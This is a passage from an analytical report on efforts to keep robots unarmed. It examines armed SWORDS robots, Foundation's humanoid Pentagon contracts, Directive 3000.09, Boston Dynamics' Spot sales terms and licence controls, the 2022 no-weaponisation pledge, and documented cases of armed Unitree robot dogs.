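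A binding treaty with another country delayed an armed robot by a little over two months, and no one can show that the 2013 disclaimer did as much. However, a Pentagon committee decided what the treaty meant, and the Air Force, which wanted the weapon, lobbied for the interpretation the committee adopted.

### TALON and SWORDS

TALON, one of the military robots that went to Fukushima, is a small tracked machine made by Foster-Miller, which the British defence firm QinetiQ later bought. Soldiers in Iraq sent it to inspect roadside bombs. "It's better than getting a soldier blown up," an Army engineer who had used one there said in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, a story from DVIDS, the military's own news service.

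The armed version, SWORDS, carried a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a terminal. Its manufacturer, Foster-Miller, spent several years persuading the Defense Department to send some to Iraq for testing, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010) reports that in December 2004 a Pentagon website predicted that soldiers might have armed robots by early 2005. Three SWORDS robots reached Iraq in June 2007.

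The robots don't appear to have fired a shot in combat. Shay, who was an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote that the Army stopped the test before they did, and she quotes a programme office statement that soldiers had used them for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the gun in combat. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* (2008) that the robots were still in Iraq, but in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior officers thought it unsafe to let them roam. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller wondered why, in that case, the Army didn't "just put it on a tripod".

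Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said the turret had moved without a command. The gun never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". Almost a decade later, Magnuson's column *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* gave a slightly different account, in which the whole robot had moved by itself while officers were watching a demonstration shortly before deployment. The Army had approved another 80 robots but never paid for them. When the column was published, the Army had no armed ground robots, although the Marines had funded a successor and demonstrated it in a mock village in 2010.

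Fahey worried that a single bad accident might keep armed robots out of the Army for 10 to 20 years. No promise held SWORDS back, and this fear seems to have restrained his colleagues more than any public statement about robots has.

There was also less to gain from arming a robot on the ground. Shay points out that a satellite link adds about half a second between an obstacle appearing on camera and the operator's command reaching the machine. In that time, a robot moving through a tunnel at three feet per second would travel 18 inches and might already have hit a bomb. Concrete and steel also weaken the radio signal, so in a town the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. A SWORDS operator would still have been near the shooting, while Predator's crew could fire at targets in Afghanistan from a car park at CIA headquarters in Virginia.

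### What Foundation's $24 million covers

Foundation, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, makes a humanoid robot called Phantom. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that the company had recently signed a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. TIME had already reported the $24 million in March as the combined value of research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, so it probably isn't a single contract. The Independent (Uganda) reprinted the TIME article as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026).

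The nearest thing to a public record is a review of federal contracting data by the television station NBC Bay Area. It found at least $18 million in contracts for research, logistics and equipment manufacturing, according to Abdullahi's February summary in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026). The missing $6 million could be later awards, or ones the reporters didn't find. Some of the contracts, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, came with Foundation's purchase of a company called Boardwalk, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. Nobody has reported a bulk order for robots.

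Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, told the BBC that the American pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them, in a report that Hiru News reprinted as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. But Foundation was also due to work with a Marine Corps course on training Phantoms to place explosives on doors, so that troops can break in more safely. That is close to what the police robot did in Dallas, so a programme can leave out firing and still teach a robot much of what it would need to kill someone.

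One source, *Why a SPAC for Agility makes sense* in the newsletter Robots and Startups, contradicts Pathak's account. It mentions in passing that Foundation is working with the Pentagon to test humanoids that fire mortars, but gives no details. The contracts would settle the question, but their terms don't seem to be public.

Much of this rests on the company's word, which has not always been reliable. In 2024 CNBC reported that Foundation had told potential investors that General Motors had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied it, and Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, confirmed that GM was right. The contracts are also somewhat unreliable evidence of what the armed forces want, because President Trump's son Eric is an investor in the company and an adviser to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called the contracts "corruption in plain sight".

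### What Phantom has done so far

Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026. They have moved supplies and mapped the insides of buildings there, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Pathak says weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine but does not say what it has involved. The Next Web wrote last spring that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict.

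The Phantom robot is a long way from being a soldier. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) describes a visit in February during which a Phantom held a revolver, a shotgun and a replica rifle, but a Phantom also collapsed more than once. In June, a BBC reporter saw one handling children's coloured blocks to collect data on how objects behave. It had no battery, could not get up after a fall, and did not yet have proper wrists. Foundation says its next model will fix most of these problems.

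### The company's case for arming humanoids

Pathak's main argument is about entering buildings, where soldiers often die in doorways and corridors. An unarmed robot could go in first, but he thinks the enemy would stay hidden from it. "So you have to be first body and deadly," he said. The same idea was behind SWORDS. Shay argued against it in 2010, saying that an unarmed robot that comes under fire has already shown the soldiers outside that the building is dangerous, while an armed one may shoot someone who is surrendering or isn't a fighter. Her point weakens if enemies learn to ignore unarmed robots, as Pathak expects.

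He also says that humanoids would be more precise than air strikes, since they could walk to a target instead of destroying the building around it. That may be true, but air strikes are easy to beat on precision, and a trained soldier is a harder comparison. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida institute that came second in DARPA's contest, told the BBC that such systems cannot yet handle open-ended uncertainty. People have fooled them by turning somersaults or wearing cardboard boxes.

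LeBlanc, a former Marine, argues that a humanoid robot could in principle use the armed forces' huge stocks of guns, grenade launchers and vehicles, all of which were made for human bodies. But a tracked robot doesn't need hands to fire a gun mounted on it. The robots that armies use in Ukraine move on wheels or tracks, or occasionally on four legs, and are much cheaper to replace than humanoids.

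The most ambitious claim is that robot armies would prevent wars. Pathak believes many wars would end before they started if the United States could show 100,000 working robots. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities argued the opposite to TIME: "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." Both assume that robots would spare the lives of the side that sends them, but they disagree about what leaders would do if they could fight without risking their own soldiers. A weak opponent facing an army that loses only machines has good reason to fear that Kavanagh is right.

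Pathak says that China is pursuing the technology and that the West has to keep up, and he considers it dangerous that other makers of legged robots have come out against weapons. A company can therefore use its competitors' pledges to promote its own robots. Foundation says it is the only American firm developing humanoids specifically for a broad range of military work.

China is interested in military humanoids. Two days after robot games in Beijing this August, where a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, the Chinese army's official newspaper called such machines "combatants" and urged researchers to speed up their move from laboratories to training grounds. In *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, the robotics researcher Walia (2026) treats this as a serious warning. At an event for military cadets in Nanjing, China has also demonstrated a humanoid that copies a person's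 movements. But some widely shared videos of a Chinese robot army turned out to be AI-generated fakes, and there seems to be no good evidence of Chinese humanoids in combat units.

American officials who believe a rival will field a robot army will find it harder to turn down companies like Foundation, or to promise not to arm humanoids themselves, even if no rival has one yet. But the newspaper's appeal came months after Foundation's contracts, so it can't explain them.

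### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on such machines is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. This is looser than the rule described by The Next Web, which wrote that the directive requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to approve each use of lethal force.

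The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve certain weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not prohibit armed humanoids. An armed Phantom would probably need the senior review if it chose its own targets, but probably not if a soldier chose every target.

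Foundation's stated policy is that a human should approve lethal force, but Pathak told the BBC he would allow exceptions, for instance when the robot might have to fire to avert a catastrophe. The directive would not automatically forbid such exceptions.

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, eight months before DARPA unveiled Atlas. So when DARPA said it was not interested in designing weapons, the Pentagon already had a procedure for approving autonomous weapons.

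Foundation's contracts do not breach the 2013 statement, because DARPA made it about one programme and the Army, Navy and Air Force are now paying a different company for a different robot. But the contracts show that the statement was not a lasting policy of the department. A Pentagon spokesman told TIME this year that the department "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes".

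### The robots that stayed unarmed

These cases don't establish that the Pentagon usually arms its robots, because robots associated with combat get more attention than drones that only take photographs. Predator is famous because the Air Force armed it, SWORDS made the news because it had a gun, and reporters visit Foundation because it talks about robot soldiers.

In August 2007 the Army and Marines had more than 5,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, all but a handful of them unarmed. The three SWORDS robots made up fewer than one in 1,600. Three years later Shay put the number of ground robots the military had deployed at 6,000 or more, and most of those in use were still doing reconnaissance or bomb disposal. Any particular robot in Iraq was very likely to do the job it was built for.

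It was a much worse guide to what the department would do with the design. Most TALON machines stayed unarmed, but the Army armed a version of the model, so whether TALON counts as an armed robot depends on whether we count machines or models. The armed version also failed, as many have. In 1971 the Air Force fired a missile from a Firebee target drone but never put the armed drone into service. The Navy had a drone helicopter that could carry torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but retired it without ever using those weapons from it in combat.

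Measuring how often the Pentagon later armed robot programmes that began without weapons would require a list of all such programmes, including the ones it quietly cancelled. Nobody seems to have published one.

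## Boston Dynamics' sales terms for Spot

Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot, under a contract in which the buyer agrees not to arm it, a condition that Predator and TALON never had. The company put Spot on sale online in June 2020 for just under $75,000, and online buyers had to accept that condition from the first day, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000*. The robot weighs 75 pounds, climbs stairs and can open doors. About 2,000 are now in operation, according to Kelly (2025) in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, and most of the company's customers are industrial, such as manufacturers and utilities.

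### What the buyer agrees to

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020, version dated 11 December 2025) prohibits buyers from intentionally using Spot "as a weapon" or "to enable any weapon". It also prohibits using Spot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal". Under the terms, any such use is "at your own risk".

The wording is broader than a ban on mounting a gun on the robot. "To enable any weapon" could cover a Spot that carries ammunition, or one that finds a target for someone else's gun, much as the Predator drone's laser did over Kosovo. A court might have to decide how far the phrase goes. The ban on intimidation applies even when there is no weapon.

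Buyers must also follow Boston Dynamics' ethical principles, in which the company itself pledges that "We will not weaponize our robots." It adds that it will not "authorize nor partner with" anyone who wants to use them "as weapons or autonomous targeting systems". The company repeated the pledge in the 2022 open letter, which it organised.

Boston Dynamics and a customer can change the contract by written agreement, so the contract alone would not stop the company from selling an armed Spot to an army that asked for one. Only the pledge rules that out, and the company could withdraw the pledge without owing anyone damages.

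Neither text excludes soldiers or police. The company's principles describe work for government customers responsible for safety and security as part of its mission, provided that those customers follow the terms. Under the terms, an army can therefore buy Spot and send it into a building ahead of its soldiers, but can't mount a rifle on it.

American police forces have extra duties. Before the first robot arrives, they must adopt and publish a policy on how they will use it, which should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponisation. They must also take a training course. Foreign police and armies do not have to publish a policy.

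### What the company can do about a breach

The company has the most control over a Spot before it ships. It checks buyers against the US government's list of people barred from receiving American exports, according to Vice's *Boston Dynamics*, and it told Kelly that public-safety customers must outline exactly how they will use the robot. It sometimes refuses a sale. Michael Perry, its vice-president of business development, told Digital Trends in early 2021 that he had turned down a "pretty lucrative" order from a haunted house that wanted Spots to make visitors jump (*They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*).

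The buyer owns the robot once it arrives, and nothing in the terms lets the company take it back after a breach. The table lists the steps described in the terms and the company's statements, and how each would affect a robot that its owner already has and keeps offline.

| Step | What it involves | Effect on a delivered robot kept offline |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the sale | The company declines an order because of the intended use | None, except that the owner can't buy more |
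| Void the warranty | The owner loses free repair of defects, which lasts 12 months unless a service plan extends it | The robot keeps walking, but the owner pays for repairs |
| Withhold service and updates | The company declines to repair the robot or improve its software | Slight at first, then larger as parts wear out |
| End the licence and disable the robot | The right to use the software ends at once, and the company may switch off some or all functions | Probably none until the licence stored on the robot expires |
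| Sue | The terms lift their usual limits on damages for prohibited uses | Works wherever the robot is, if the company can prove the breach |

Disabling the robot is the most drastic of these and the hardest to assess from outside. Under the terms, the licence ends "automatically and immediately" when someone uses Spot as a weapon. This changes the user's legal rights but doesn't physically stop the robot. Perry said in 2021 that the company could not just "flip a switch". He said that if it learned someone was using a robot illegally or harmfully, it would revoke the licence, and the robot could no longer connect to the company's server for periodic updates and "won't be active anymore". He did not say how long this would take.

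In code for programmers, Boston Dynamics (2022) defines a licence as a file that covers one robot's serial number, lists the features the owner may use, and has start and end dates. A robot can fetch licence updates automatically from a company server. But owners who keep their robots offline can load licences by hand, according to release notes reposted by the reseller Sphere Drones. This suggests that an owner who breached the terms could keep the robot offline and use it until the old licence expired.

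The licence's end date is the only feature here that might work on an offline robot. If licences lasted three months, for example, even an army that kept its Spots offline would have to request new licences four times a year, and the company could refuse. Boston Dynamics sets the length in each sales order, and I would not assume it is short, because a factory that has paid $100,000 for a robot does not want it to stop in the middle of an inspection.

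There are also arguments against letting a seller control a robot after the sale. Vice thought it was good that Boston Dynamics lost this control, because companies already use licences to restrict what people do with things they own. A police force would also worry that a robot its maker can switch off might stop during a hostage rescue. A more reliable off switch would give such customers more reason to keep their robots offline.

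### The paintball gun

The terms had their first public test eight months after Spot went on sale. MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective known for publicity stunts, bought a Spot and mounted a paintball gun on its back. On 24 February 2021, visitors to a website took two-minute turns steering the robot around a gallery and shooting at the art. MSCHF argued that Boston Dynamics' popular dancing videos made people comfortable with a machine that police and armies would eventually use to kill.

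Boston Dynamics knew about the gun because MSCHF had told it. The group had first approached the company some months earlier about an art project, and Perry suggested that Spot could paint pictures with its arm. "And then they disappeared," he said. MSCHF later returned with the gun. The group also claimed that the company had offered it two more free Spots if it removed the gun. The Daily Dot also printed the company's account, which mentions the painting suggestion but no free robots.

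The company publicly condemned the project and warned that customers who broke the terms would void their warranty. Yet Perry told Digital Trends that it was "unclear" whether the project broke them, and that the company was considering its legal options. This is odd, because buyers had been agreeing not to arm the robot since sales began. Perhaps he doubted that a paintball gun was a weapon, or that shooting at paintings in an empty room could harm or intimidate anybody. Either way, the rule was not clear enough for a senior executive to say whether it covered a robot carrying a paintball gun.

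The event went ahead and ended with Spot malfunctioning, according to The Conversation. There seems to be no public evidence that Boston Dynamics caused the malfunction, revoked the licence or sued.

Boston Dynamics could hardly have had an easier case to enforce, since MSCHF announced its plan in advance, broadcast it live and ran the robot over the internet. But a paintball gun in a gallery was a trivial breach, if it was one, and punishing artists would have looked bad. MSCHF was rather hoping for a shutdown, which its programmer said would bring "a whole second wave of press". Boston Dynamics might well act differently if someone mounted a real gun, but the episode left its strongest remedy untested.

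### Police and soldiers

Boston Dynamics says more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot. The Massachusetts State Police tried it as a remote camera in 2019, then bought one in 2020 and another in 2022, for about $250,000 each with accessories. In 2024 they used a Spot to assess a chemical accident at a middle school.

That March they also sent one into a house in Hyannis, on Cape Cod, where a man had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. A presenter in a Boston Dynamics webinar said the robot searched two floors. Futurism reported that someone inside shot the robot three times, in what appears to be the same incident. Police used the robot to corner the man and then used tear gas. "The suspect was stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'" the trooper who operated the robot told Kelly.

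The robot in Hyannis was unarmed, and it may well have taken three bullets that would otherwise have hit an officer. But the terms also forbid intimidation, and cornering a man with a machine that startles him comes close to that. The terms prohibit only intentional intimidation, so the police could answer that they meant to find him, not frighten him. Boston Dynamics evidently saw no problem, because it used the case to promote Spot to other police forces.

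New York's police department ended its $94,000 contract for Spot early in 2021 after people objected to videos of the robot entering a public housing project, according to Gizmodo. Critics complained about the cost and about surveillance. The police later bought two of the robots. No one seems to have accused them of arming Spot, and Boston Dynamics' terms played no visible part in either decision.

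The French army tested Spot in exercises in 2021, the Dutch defence ministry is a customer, and the Pentagon has bought Spots. Military use breaches the terms only if someone uses the robot to harm, intimidate or help a weapon. Scouting for riflemen is a borderline case. An autonomous targeting system would break the ethical principles, but a soldier who decides where to shoot after watching Spot's video is not using such a system.

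The current terms also would not require a foreign army to notify Boston Dynamics before taking Spot on an exercise like the French one, or to describe what happened there.

### The ICE contract

On 27 August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, published a forecast of a purchase called "Boston Dynamics SPOT Robots Procurement". According to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026), ICE expected to spend between $1 million and $2 million without inviting rival bids, and named an Army base in Georgia as the work site. That budget would buy four to eight robots with accessories at the price the Massachusetts police paid, or 10 to 20 robots at Spot's starting price of about $100,000.

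A forecast does not commit an agency to anything, and neither did the market-research notice that Caldwell (2026) reported two days later. But *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that by 29 September ICE had a contract to start using Spot to search places that could be dangerous to people, such as tunnels at the Mexican border.

ICE's stated purposes for the robots do not include weapons. The forecast was about inspecting hazardous places, and, as Berkemeyer noted, a senior homeland security official told NBC News that the robots would not make arrests. If ICE keeps to those purposes, it will be well within Boston Dynamics' terms.

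Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagined immigration agents using Spots to herd migrants they were chasing, which on a plain reading would break the sales terms' ban on intimidation. He argued in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* that the only checks at that moment would be the agent holding the controller, the network settings the government had chosen, and the prospect of lawsuits and oversight afterwards, "not a vendor override". Public information about the licence system supports his argument. Even if Boston Dynamics could disable a connected robot within the hour, the chase would be over before the company found out about it and acted.

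The Boston radio station WBUR asked Boston Dynamics what it does when a customer breaks its terms or principles, and got no answer, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). The written terms give the company remedies, but it is unclear whether it would use them against a federal agency that might order more robots. The company has promised only "appropriate measures".

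### Harm without a weapon

Many of Spot's critics worry more about what the robot can do unarmed than about guns. In 2022 Gizmodo asked what would happen if Spot carried ammunition for infantry, or helped New York police choose people to stop and frisk. Vice warned the same year about combat uses "just shy of being 'weaponized'". Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, told FedScoop that "the last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped canine that can open doors".

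Critics of Spot are concerned about the people it is sent to watch. Boston Dynamics replies that it does not allow weapons, and that its robots "keep people out of harm's way" by detecting gas, inspecting suspicious packages and searching unstable buildings. This is true, and it probably covers everything most owners use the robot for, but it doesn't address the critics' concern because it is about the safety of the people who send the robot in.

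The critics are right about the texts on surveillance. The company won't work with anyone who wants to use Spot to violate privacy or civil rights laws, but its terms allow police to film a crowd or a doorway with the robot wherever the law does. The critics have a weaker case on intimidation, which the terms explicitly forbid, and the haunted house suggests that the company has sometimes taken that ban seriously. A better complaint would be that the company seems to hold a haunted house to a stricter standard than a police force.

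Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that "you can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company" and that legislators should set the rules. Boston Dynamics supports laws on the safe use of robots in its principles, so it and Lipton disagree less than her remark suggests, but a law on weapons alone would not address most of her concerns.

### How a breach would come to light

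Boston Dynamics is unlikely to detect an armed Spot from the data it receives. According to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, the robot works without an internet connection. When it does connect, it sends the company figures such as how far it has walked and how often it has fallen, which wouldn't reveal a weapon, but no images or sound. Owners of the Enterprise version can turn off even these figures, which is hard to reconcile with the company's requirement that owners periodically connect through the robot's tablet to pass on diagnostic data. Fuller logs, which may include pictures, reach the company only if the owner chooses to send them.

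These privacy rules are reasonable, since a power station, for example, would not want its robot's camera sending pictures to the manufacturer. But they also mean the company will usually learn of a breach of its sales terms from the news or from the customer, as it did with MSCHF.

There appear to be no public reports of anyone using a Spot to shoot or blow up a person. I take that as fairly good evidence that American police have complied, because dozens of units have had Spots for years and a killing by a police robot would almost certainly become public, as the one in Dallas did. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence of compliance on a foreign army's training ground, where no one has to tell the company anything, or in an immigration raid in which agents used the robot to frighten people. In those cases, violations could just as well have gone undetected.

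Customers who comply may not be doing so because of the terms. A factory has no use for an armed robot. Police who want a robot for more forceful work can buy a different one, and ICE recently spent about $78,000 on a Canadian robot that can deploy smoke bombs. The terms demonstrably changed the outcome for the haunted house, whose owners told Boston Dynamics what they wanted the robots for before they paid.

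## The 2022 open letter and Unitree's armed robot dogs

Boston Dynamics can hold its own buyers to Spot's sales terms, but it has no say over anyone else's robots. On 6 October 2022 it and five other organisations published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, in which they all pledged not to arm theirs. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* printed the text and named the other signers:

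- Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids
- ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots
- Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of wheeled research robots
- Open Robotics, which publishes free software that many robots run on
- Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree's pledge has been tested the hardest. Michael Martina of Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, about nine times the number of Spots in operation. Between 2022 and 2025, people in Russia, the United States and China mounted guns or rocket launchers on Unitree robots.

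### What the signers promised

The letter followed several months of online videos in which people strapped guns to commercial robots. Crowe (2022) noted in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that some signers had made the robots in those videos. The signers blamed "a small number of people" for "makeshift efforts", so they seem to have been thinking mainly of amateurs rather than armies.

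In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, as posted on the website of its organiser, Boston Dynamics, the six signers first promise that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them. Each signer can keep this promise by its own conduct, and it probably required little change from them, since none was in the business of selling armed robots.

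The signers did not define "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, pointed out in *Robotics industry takes a stand* that a signer could still work with an army on other kinds of robots. It also noted that Hyundai Rotem, part of the same group as Boston Dynamics, was developing an armed legged robot for counter-terrorism and had based another military robot on Spot. Hyundai Rotem did not sign the letter.

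The open letter did not define "weaponize". Brendan Schulman, Boston Dynamics' head of policy, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it meant "any device on the robot that is designed to harm humans", according to The American Genius. That would cover a rifle mounted on the robot, but not a camera that finds targets for someone else to shoot. Spot's sales terms are stricter, because they also forbid using the robot to enable a weapon.

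The second promise is not to "support others" in arming the robots. Support could mean anything from engineering help to an ordinary sale or repair, but Open Robotics explained that it used the term narrowly. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the organisation acknowledged that its permissive licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of weapons, and promised only to withhold its own expertise and labour from people who build them. Open Robotics grew out of the foundation that wrote the similarly unrestricted simulator for DARPA's contest.

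A user of the organisation's own forum complained in a post, *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, that developers of the US Army's robotic combat vehicles were using Clearpath's Husky and Warthog robots to work out the vehicles' logic. This is only one person's claim, and even if it is right, the letter does not settle whether a wheeled robot has "advanced mobility", or whether it counts as support for weaponisation if software tested on an unarmed robot later steers an armed one.

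Third, the signers promised that "when possible" they would carefully review how customers intended to use the robots. Boston Dynamics can do this fairly easily, since it sells an expensive machine to a few hundred or a few thousand buyers. Unitree's cheaper robots have been on sale on Amazon, so the company may never learn who ends up with one.

The fourth promise was to "explore the development of technological features" that could reduce the risk. A company could keep that promise without developing any. Schulman's examples of possible features were remote identification (which American law requires for drones), data logging, payload detection, and a way to disable a robot remotely. Payload detection would be hard to get right, although it sounds the most direct. A robot may be able to sense four extra kilograms, but it would also need to distinguish a rifle from a gas detector.

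Four years later, no signer seems to have announced a feature of this kind as a result of the letter. Boston Dynamics can revoke a Spot's software licence, but it could already do so in 2021.

The signers added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The American Genius took this to mean that the signers condone soldiers and police using armed versions of their robots. That is probably a misreading, because the sentence is about technologies that already existed, such as missiles and armed drones, and the pledge makes no exception for government customers. But the wording is loose enough that a company under pressure from its own government could try to use it to justify arming its robots, especially now that some armies have armed robot dogs.

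### What the signers left out

Nobody outside the six companies is responsible for checking whether they keep the pledge. A signer that finds one of its robots carrying a gun does not have to tell the other signers or the public. There is no penalty for a breach and no procedure for removing a signer. ANYbotics' copy of the letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, still listed Unitree as a signer in July 2026, a month after the Pentagon named Unitree a Chinese military company.

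The signers also made no rule about resale. They could have promised to bind every buyer and dealer by contract, as Boston Dynamics tries to do with Spot. Without such a rule, a robot can pass through two or three owners before someone arms it, and its maker will not have broken the pledge.

Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* called the letter non-binding. The signers themselves wrote that their commitment alone was "not enough" and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse. In *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022), a Boston Dynamics spokesperson said the company hoped the coalition's "strength in numbers" would encourage policymakers to act. It is fairer to judge the letter partly as a request for legislation than only as a pledge, and lawmakers in some American states have since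 written bills.

The six original signers urged every robotics organisation to make a similar pledge, and Boston Dynamics' page still invites others to join theirs, but no one else appears to have signed.

### Unitree's denial before it signed

In July 2022, before Unitree signed the open letter, a video showed one of its robot dogs firing a weapon. The Russian hoverbike maker Alexander Atamanov had reportedly armed it, according to Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized* (2022). The following month, an exhibitor at an arms fair near Moscow showed a robot dog in a black suit with a rocket launcher on its back. It looked very much like Unitree's Go1, a small model that anyone could order online. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* identifies both robots as Unitree's and their weapons as a submachine gun and an RPG-26 anti-armour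 launcher.

Chen Li, a co-founder of Unitree, responded the day after the footage from the fair began to circulate. He said that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military applications, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. Unitree said it could not trace the robot's origin and blamed resellers. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, has had similar trouble.

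When Unitree signed the letter seven weeks later, it knew that strangers had armed its robots and that it had no way to find out how they had got them. It may have signed because the Russian footage alarmed it, or because the letter was an easy way to repair its reputation abroad. Signing took so little effort that a company with either motive would have done it, so it doesn't show which one Unitree had. Unitree could have shown it was serious by announcing changes to how it dealt with resellers, but it does not seem to have done so.

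### Where armed Unitree robots have appeared

The table lists the main public cases, with the model that the evidence best supports.

| Date | Who had the robot | Model | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Russian hoverbike maker, reportedly | Unitree, exact model uncertain | Probably a submachine gun |
| August 2022 | Exhibitor at a Moscow arms fair | Probably Go1 | Rocket launcher |
| 9 September 2023 | US Marines in California | Go1 | Training rocket launcher |
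| May 2024 | Chinese army in Cambodia | B1 | Assault rifle |
| April 2025 (video released) | Chinese military | Go2, on one account | Automatic rifle |
| July 2025 (post published) | Vocational college in Chongqing | Two Unitree robots, models not given | Rifle on one, rocket launcher on the other |

As far as is publicly known, the US military was the first to arm a Unitree robot after Unitree signed the open letter. At the Twentynine Palms base in California, Marines and scientists from the Office of Naval Research fired a rocket from what they called a "robotic goat". An officer quoted in *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (Bray, 2023) said that the robot could carry the weapon closer to the target while a Marine stayed behind cover and released the weapon's safety catches from there.

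A Marine spokesman confirmed to Marine Corps Times that Unitree had made the robot (*Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon*, 2023). He said the Marines were testing a remote trigger and the robot was just a platform for it. The launcher was a training version that fires a small 21mm rocket, and the robot stood still between sandbags. A basic Go1 cost $2,700 at the time. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, dates the test to November, but the Marines themselves date it to 9 September.

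In May 2024, the Chinese army showed two robot dogs at Golden Dragon, its annual exercise with Cambodia. The NZ Herald reported that Chinese state television broadcast footage of one firing a rifle from its back, with Unitree's name visible on the machine. A soldier called it "a new team member" for fighting in cities.

Accounts differ over which models these were. Majumdar, in *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat*, reports that the army used a robot weighing about 15 kilograms for reconnaissance and one weighing about 50 kilograms that could also strike targets. Those weights fit Unitree's Go2 and its much larger B1. Martina also identifies the robot that fired the rifle on state television as a modified B1. The army's armed robot in Cambodia was therefore probably not one of Unitree's cheap consumer models, contrary to the common impression.

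In April 2025 China's military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot runs beside soldiers and shoots a target with a rifle. Kharon reports that a close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. The video may have cut between two robots, so the one in the close-up might not be the one that fired, but Kharon's identification is the best available.

Three months later, a college in Chongqing posted a demonstration in which one Unitree robot carried a rifle and another fired a rocket across an athletics field, setting a target on fire as people cheered. State media said students, staff and a military training team had developed it together.

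### Did Unitree break its promise?

Reports about Unitree tend to conflate three accusations: that it armed robots, that it knowingly supplied them to people who would arm them, and that it failed to prevent others from arming them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these accusations than for others.

No public evidence shows that Unitree mounted a weapon on anything. Its logo on an armed robot shows only that Unitree made the robot. Nobody suggests that Unitree helped the Marines arm a robot in California, though that robot also carried a genuine Unitree logo. In an August 2025 statement, the company said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Charles Sun, who quotes the statement in War on the Rocks' *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, thinks that Unitree "isn't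 really lying". He argues that the Chinese state can bring the army to a company like Unitree without a direct order or a classified contract.

The accusation that Unitree knowingly supplied China's military is harder to assess. Unitree says it does not sell to the military, and told reporters in May 2024 that it had no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties". It is unclear how the army got its robots. But Unitree's sales to universities are hard to reconcile with such a broad denial.

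Kharon examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold government or military licences for classified defence work. They include Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States put under export restrictions in 2020 for trying to get American technology for Chinese missile programmes. Many universities do both civilian and military research, and a robotics department may have civilian reasons to buy a robot dog. Tongji University, for example, which has bid for army contracts, said its $1.15 million order in March 2025 was for research and student training.

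The most damaging case for Unitree is North University of China, which is known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, the university gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". Unitree had promised two months earlier to review its customers' intended uses when possible. If Unitree sold the robot directly, it could have reviewed the intended use, because the university had put it in writing. But a dealer may have handled the sale, in which case Unitree might not have seen the documents. The documents are evidence about a university laboratory, not about the robots in the army's videos.

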